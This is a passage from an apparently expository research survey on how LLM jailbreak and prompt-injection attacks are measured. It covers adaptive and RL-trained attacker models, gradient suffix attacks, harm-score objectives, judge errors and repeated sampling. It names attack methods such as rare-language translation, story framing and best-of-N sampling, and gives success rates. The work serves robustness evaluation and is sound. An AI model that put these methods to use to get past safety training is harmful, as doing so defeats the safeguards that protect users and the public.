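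People also miss attacks that work. They succeeded on 51.7 per cent of requests against circuit breakers, but a year later Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on every request it tried from the same benchmark. The two tests may differ in the exact model and the judging, but the human figure was evidently also a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed.

### Attackers that learn from failed attempts

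"Multi-turn" can refer to a single conversation or to a series of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) uses the first meaning and defines a multi-turn jailbreak as a conversation in which each reply depends on everything said so far. Early messages may be harmless and only set the scene. In the second meaning, an adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to plan later ones, and can do so even if the target keeps no record of them.

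*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) mainly measures the second effect. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to get another to, for example, reveal a secret or approve something it should reject. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and keeps its memory of earlier ones, while the target starts a fresh session each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

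After the first attempt, the success rates were 0 per cent against Claude, 0 per cent against GPT and 1 per cent against Gemini. After 15 attempts they were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent, and still rising. A test with one message per contest would have made all three models look nearly unbreakable.

More attempts help an attacker even without learning, so Jain, Hartmann and Li tested how much of the gain came from learning. On three scenarios, attackers that had 15 attempts and could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The test was small and used selected scenarios, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

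Memory also helped the defenders. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4 per cent of contests when the target had no memory of earlier attempts and 31.5 per cent when it did. When the attacker's instructions were also adapted to a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 14.8 per cent. A long conversation may therefore help a skilled person build up context, but may also make a clumsy attacker's repeated attempts easier to recognise. Attackers can often avoid that problem by opening a new chat.

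The benchmark also helps explain why lists of old attacks have such low success rates. When Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed 62 successful series of attempts unchanged, the attacks worked again on the same model in 67.2 per cent of trials, but on the other two models in only 11.8 per cent. A new model can therefore pass a test made of recorded attacks just because those attacks exploited some other model's weaknesses.

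The benchmark's evidence that its three attackers find different weaknesses is less convincing. Pooling them produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the count treats any two differently worded messages as distinct, and the pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 are just the sums of each attacker's successes. Pooling also used three times as many contests, and the best attacker would probably have found about three times as many inputs if it had run three times. Showing that the attackers complement each other would require counting the scenarios that only one of them could break.

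### An attacker trained against its targets

Reinforcement learning can also turn a language model into a general-purpose attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. It was trained to carry out prompt injection against a changing set of models while those models were trained to resist it. During an attack, it can test drafts on the target and revise them.

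OpenAI reports that in scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red averaged a success rate of 84 per cent, and people 13 per cent. This need not conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that human attackers broke every scenario. Nasr and colleagues pooled their participants, and a group can break every scenario between them even if their average success rate is low. The *GPT-Red* paper adds that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may think of kinds of attack that it would never try.

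Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts, and all of the recorded human attacks from the competition failed. This is a large improvement on earlier models, but it may not extend to other attacks, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red. Mazeika and colleagues had similarly trained R2D2 on GCG, and it resisted GCG much better than other attacks. The recorded human attacks were a fixed list, so they don't show what people could do by adapting to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had also had less training on long conversations and requests for harmful content than on prompt injection.

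### Two ways to break Meta-SecAlign

In 2026, gradient attacks written by AI agents succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had earlier broken 96 per cent of the time by rewriting text. This result seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' judgement that gradient attacks are unreliable, but the two experiments had little in common besides the target.

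| | Nasr and colleagues | *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make an agent carry out a planted task | Make the model print one fixed word |
| Access | Replies and actions only | Weights and gradients |
| Allowed input | Any planted text | A planted instruction with a 20-token suffix |
| Limit per attack | 800 queries | $10^{18}$ operations |

The second limit is about 2.8 hours on one GPU at the rate used earlier, $10^{14}$ operations per second. The guided search typically needed only a few dozen queries, but that count excludes the computing Gemini used to write and grade the attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

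The results don't conflict, because Nasr and colleagues were judging the gradient attacks of 2025, and *Claudini* improved on those attacks. Printing one word is also an ideal task for token-forcing, because the target text is the whole goal. An attack on an agent may succeed only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details after several other steps, and the attacker can't know in advance exactly what the agent will write before that call. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG did only about half as well on such tasks as an attack that rewrites the text, which supports Nasr and colleagues' judgement. *Claudini* doesn't report whether its new attacks would do better on these tasks.

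Still, the judgement was probably too sweeping, since tuning alone had made the older gradient attacks noticeably stronger in *Claudini*'s tests. The reliability of a gradient attack seems to depend heavily on the task and on how much work goes into preparing the attack.

### What a perfect optimiser would still miss

The main limitation of testing with suffixes is that they are only a small part of what a user could send, and better optimisers can't change that. Even if a perfect search proved that suffixes can break only 3 per cent of requests, the share that some message or conversation can break could be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent. A model can therefore resist every token optimiser and still be easy to break through conversation. The model with latent adversarial training may have been close to this in 2024, when GCG broke 2.9 per cent of requests and people broke 75.4 per cent,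 although a stronger optimiser might have broken more than GCG did.

For a chatbot that anyone can use, the second weakness matters more. Persuading a model to comply requires no access to its weights, and the 2024 red-teamers took an average of 13 to 17 minutes per successful attack. A developer who reports only that GCG failed omits the attack that most users can try.

Optimisers can also find attacks that people and language models miss. People and language models mostly write sentences that make sense, so they are unlikely to produce a string of unrelated tokens that happens to work. GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't rule out such strings. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe token optimisers as complementary to their own method.

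## Whether success rates count the right thing

An attack's success rate can mislead even if the attack searches well. If the attack targets something other than a harmful answer, the model will look more robust than it is. The attack will look stronger than it is if the judge accepts useless answers, or if it gets many more tries than the attacks it is compared with. Readers can mistake either kind of error for a difference in how well the attacks search.

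### The forced opening and what follows it

Token-forcing targets only the opening of the reply. In the 2023 contest, Straznickas and colleagues often forced that opening from Llama 2, which then refused anyway. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure on Google's Gemma, which gave a harmless answer after GCG had raised the probability of the opening above 60 per cent. A better search for the same opening wouldn't necessarily have helped the attack.

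An opening like "Sure, here's" can also be hard to force for reasons unrelated to harm. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmless request for a blog post and measured the loss on a standard opening of this kind. The loss was extremely high for several models trained to resist attacks, including one with circuit breakers. These models avoid the phrase even when they have nothing to refuse, probably because their training data contained similar openings. A high loss on the opening is therefore poor evidence that such a model would withhold a harmful answer.

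A single whitespace token can change an attack's success rate. Llama 2 starts each reply with one, which an attacker has to add to the target text by hand. GCG succeeded on 63 per cent of requests within 250 steps when Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues left the token out, and on 91 per cent when they included it.

### Optimising for harm directly

Straznickas and colleagues considered using a harm classifier as the objective but saw two problems. A gradient can't pass back through the choice of each token in the answer. The classifier's verdict also gives little guidance, because it may stay the same as the prompt gets closer to working and then flip when a single word changes.

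Geisler and colleagues get round the first problem with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. Let $h(y)$ be a judge's harm score for answer $y$, between 0 and 1. Their objective is the average score over the answers the model might give to prompt $x$:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(y)\right]$$

If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, $R(x)$ is the probability that the prompt gets a harmful answer. Its gradient is

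$$\nabla_x R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side uses the judge's score only as a number, so no gradient has to pass through the judge or the choice of tokens.

The attack estimates this average from up to four answers per step: the usual fixed opening, the model's most probable answer, a random answer, and the most probable harmful answer found so far. It gives each of the $K$ answers a weight, which is its score minus the average score of the others:

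$$w_i = h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} h(y_j)$$

Suppose the four scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first answer gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get −0.27 each, so the attack searches for token swaps that make the first answer more probable and the others less probable. If all four answers were refusals with the same score, every weight would be zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore adjust the formula slightly, so that the attack searches for swaps that make all four less probable.

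They kept GCG's standard search and tested both objectives on 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Fixed opening | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 (2 billion) | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 (7 billion) | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna (7 billion) | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

On Llama 3, GCG with its usual objective missed at least 38 per cent of requests that a suffix of the same length could break. The new objective takes about four times as much computing per step, which might explain some of the gain. But when Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with the usual objective for 5,000 steps on a subset of 50 requests, the new objective still did better for most running times.

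Their abstract gives a success rate of 50 per cent against the model with circuit breakers. That rate covers only requests for which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended Llama 3, and the search started from the harmful answers those attacks had produced. The figure that can fairly be compared with 2 per cent is 23 per cent.

A further test on Llama 3 compared how much the objective and the gradient each helped the attack. Random swaps did worse than swaps shortlisted by gradient, whichever objective was used to select among them. But random swaps selected using the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so on this model the new objective helped more than the gradient did.

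The experiment's weak point is that the same judge both guided and scored the attack on each model. An attack that maximises a judge's score may find answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and saw no systematic problem, although the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers. Sometimes a model refused in its first sentences and then gave the answer anyway, a response that an attack on the opening words would not have targeted.

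### Useless answers that count as successes

Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer that didn't contain a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43 per cent of the time. The published example stopped partway through what looked like bomb-making instructions. The full answers they got were mostly vague or incoherent.

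They built a stricter judge, a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer that agrees to help and then says nothing useful scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Five people also rated 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher on average than these people did. The average error was 0.01 for both the new judge and the HarmBench classifier that Geisler and colleagues later used.

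Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks also make a model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that a worse answer could not be a partial refusal. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping safety-trained models from refusing tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. So a jailbreak that stops a model from refusing may also leave it unable to do the task well.

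The models still looked unsafe under the stricter judge. When Souly and colleagues picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score was 0.95 on GPT-4o and 0.96 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Lenient judging still greatly inflates success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeds 96.0 per cent of the time when the judge looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent when a language model applies Souly and colleagues' criteria. One reason is that Vicuna often treated the request as a translation exercise and, in 31 of 50 answers, simply translated it back into English.

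### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge reports that an attack succeeded on 15 per cent of requests, with one answer each, and that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless answers. If $\alpha$ is the true rate and $t$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, the reported rate is

$$r = t\,\alpha + 0.10\,(1-\alpha)$$

If $t = 1$ and $r = 0.15$, then $\alpha = 0.05/0.9$, or 5.6 per cent. Out of 1,000 requests, the judge flags 150, of which about 56 are real successes and 94 are mistakes. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 12.5 per cent, so the correction needs both of the judge's error rates.

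A flawed judge can still rank two attacks correctly. If its error rates are the same for both, with $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

$$r_B - r_A = (t-f)\,(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)$$

As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the better attack gets the higher reported rate. But the error rates often depend on the attack and the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.3 million answers and found that, for particular attacks, the success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points between the two. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent.

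Such errors can also create a difference between models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues re-examined a comparison that OpenAI researchers published. According to an automated judge, OpenAI's o1 resisted about 88 per cent of jailbreaks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 79 per cent, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

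*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on the outputs of attacks. Souly and colleagues found the HarmBench judge almost unbiased, but the newer study tested judges on harder cases. Its human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore a poor guide to a judge's overall accuracy, but it does support having people check the attacks that judges count as successful.

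### One answer or a hundred

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If each answer is harmful with probability 2 per cent, a test that samples one answer finds harm 2 per cent of the time. The same formula as for groups of human attackers gives the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers is harmful:

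$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The model and the prompt are the same in both tests. The calculation holds for a single request, but an average over requests can hide differences between them. If the attack has a 4 per cent chance of success per answer on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2 per cent, but sampling 100 answers per request succeeds on only about 49 per cent of requests.

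Extra answers also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that flags 0.1 per cent of harmless answers, independently each time, would report about 10 per cent of requests as broken after 100 answers, even if every answer was harmless. At a 10 per cent error rate, it would report practically every request as broken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison and the lowest after a correction for false positives.

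Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how much sampling multiple answers adds to GCG (*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*). They optimised a suffix for 250 steps on each of 100 requests, then sampled either one answer or 50 and used the same judge in both cases.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 37% | 79% |
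| Llama 2, trained to refuse even after it starts to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when one answer is sampled, but less robust when 50 are. The extra answers take very little computing, since one GCG step takes about as much as sampling 92 of them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also finds that success rises with the number of answers, and that much of the gain comes from the first few extra samples.

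Repeated sampling can even make an attack unnecessary. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues got harmful answers to 46 per cent of requests from Llama 3.1 by sending each plain request 50 times, a higher success rate than GCG achieved with one answer per request. With 50 answers each, GCG reached 79 per cent, so its suffix did help, but comparing one GCG answer with 50 plain ones would have suggested the opposite. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, plain requests to Llama 2 never worked on a single try. After 100 tries each, half of them had produced an answer that the stricter judge counted as harmful, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42 per cent.

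Some attacks that seem to find better prompts may succeed mostly because they get more tries. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues compared the prompts from each step of five attacks with the first prompt, sampling the same number of answers for every prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR produced consistently better prompts as they went on. GCG improved mainly by reducing refusals, and the answers that weren't refusals became no more harmful.

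### Comparisons that survive

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons". A fair test of two search methods needs to use the same model, requests, judge, number of answers per request and computing budget for both.

A fair comparison of attacks needs the same set-up as well as the same model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues varied the message format, the numerical precision and the filter for forbidden tokens, and GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 ranged from 71 to 85 per cent across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Differences in the number of tries can distort comparisons more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares two attacks on Vicuna, one that uses a fictional story and one that rewrites the request. When the story gets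 one answer and the rewriting attack gets five separate searches, the rewriting attack succeeds 64 per cent of the time and the story 32 per cent. When the story gets five answers and the rewriting attack gets one search, the story succeeds 66 per cent of the time and the rewriting attack 16 per cent.

Zou and colleagues' comparison of AutoPrompt and GCG on exact texts and *Claudini*'s comparison on random targets both meet these conditions well, and neither needed a fallible harm judge. Geisler and colleagues' result on Llama 3 is still evidence about the objective, although more of the answers need checking.

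Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison of random search with and without self-transfer on Llama 2 did not equalise computing, so it doesn't show how much self-transfer helps when both use the same amount. Nasr and colleagues' tests of published defences are weaker evidence about search, because their attacks, number of tries and budgets all differed from those in the original tests. They are still strong evidence that the defences can be broken, because showing that requires only genuine successes, not a matched comparison.
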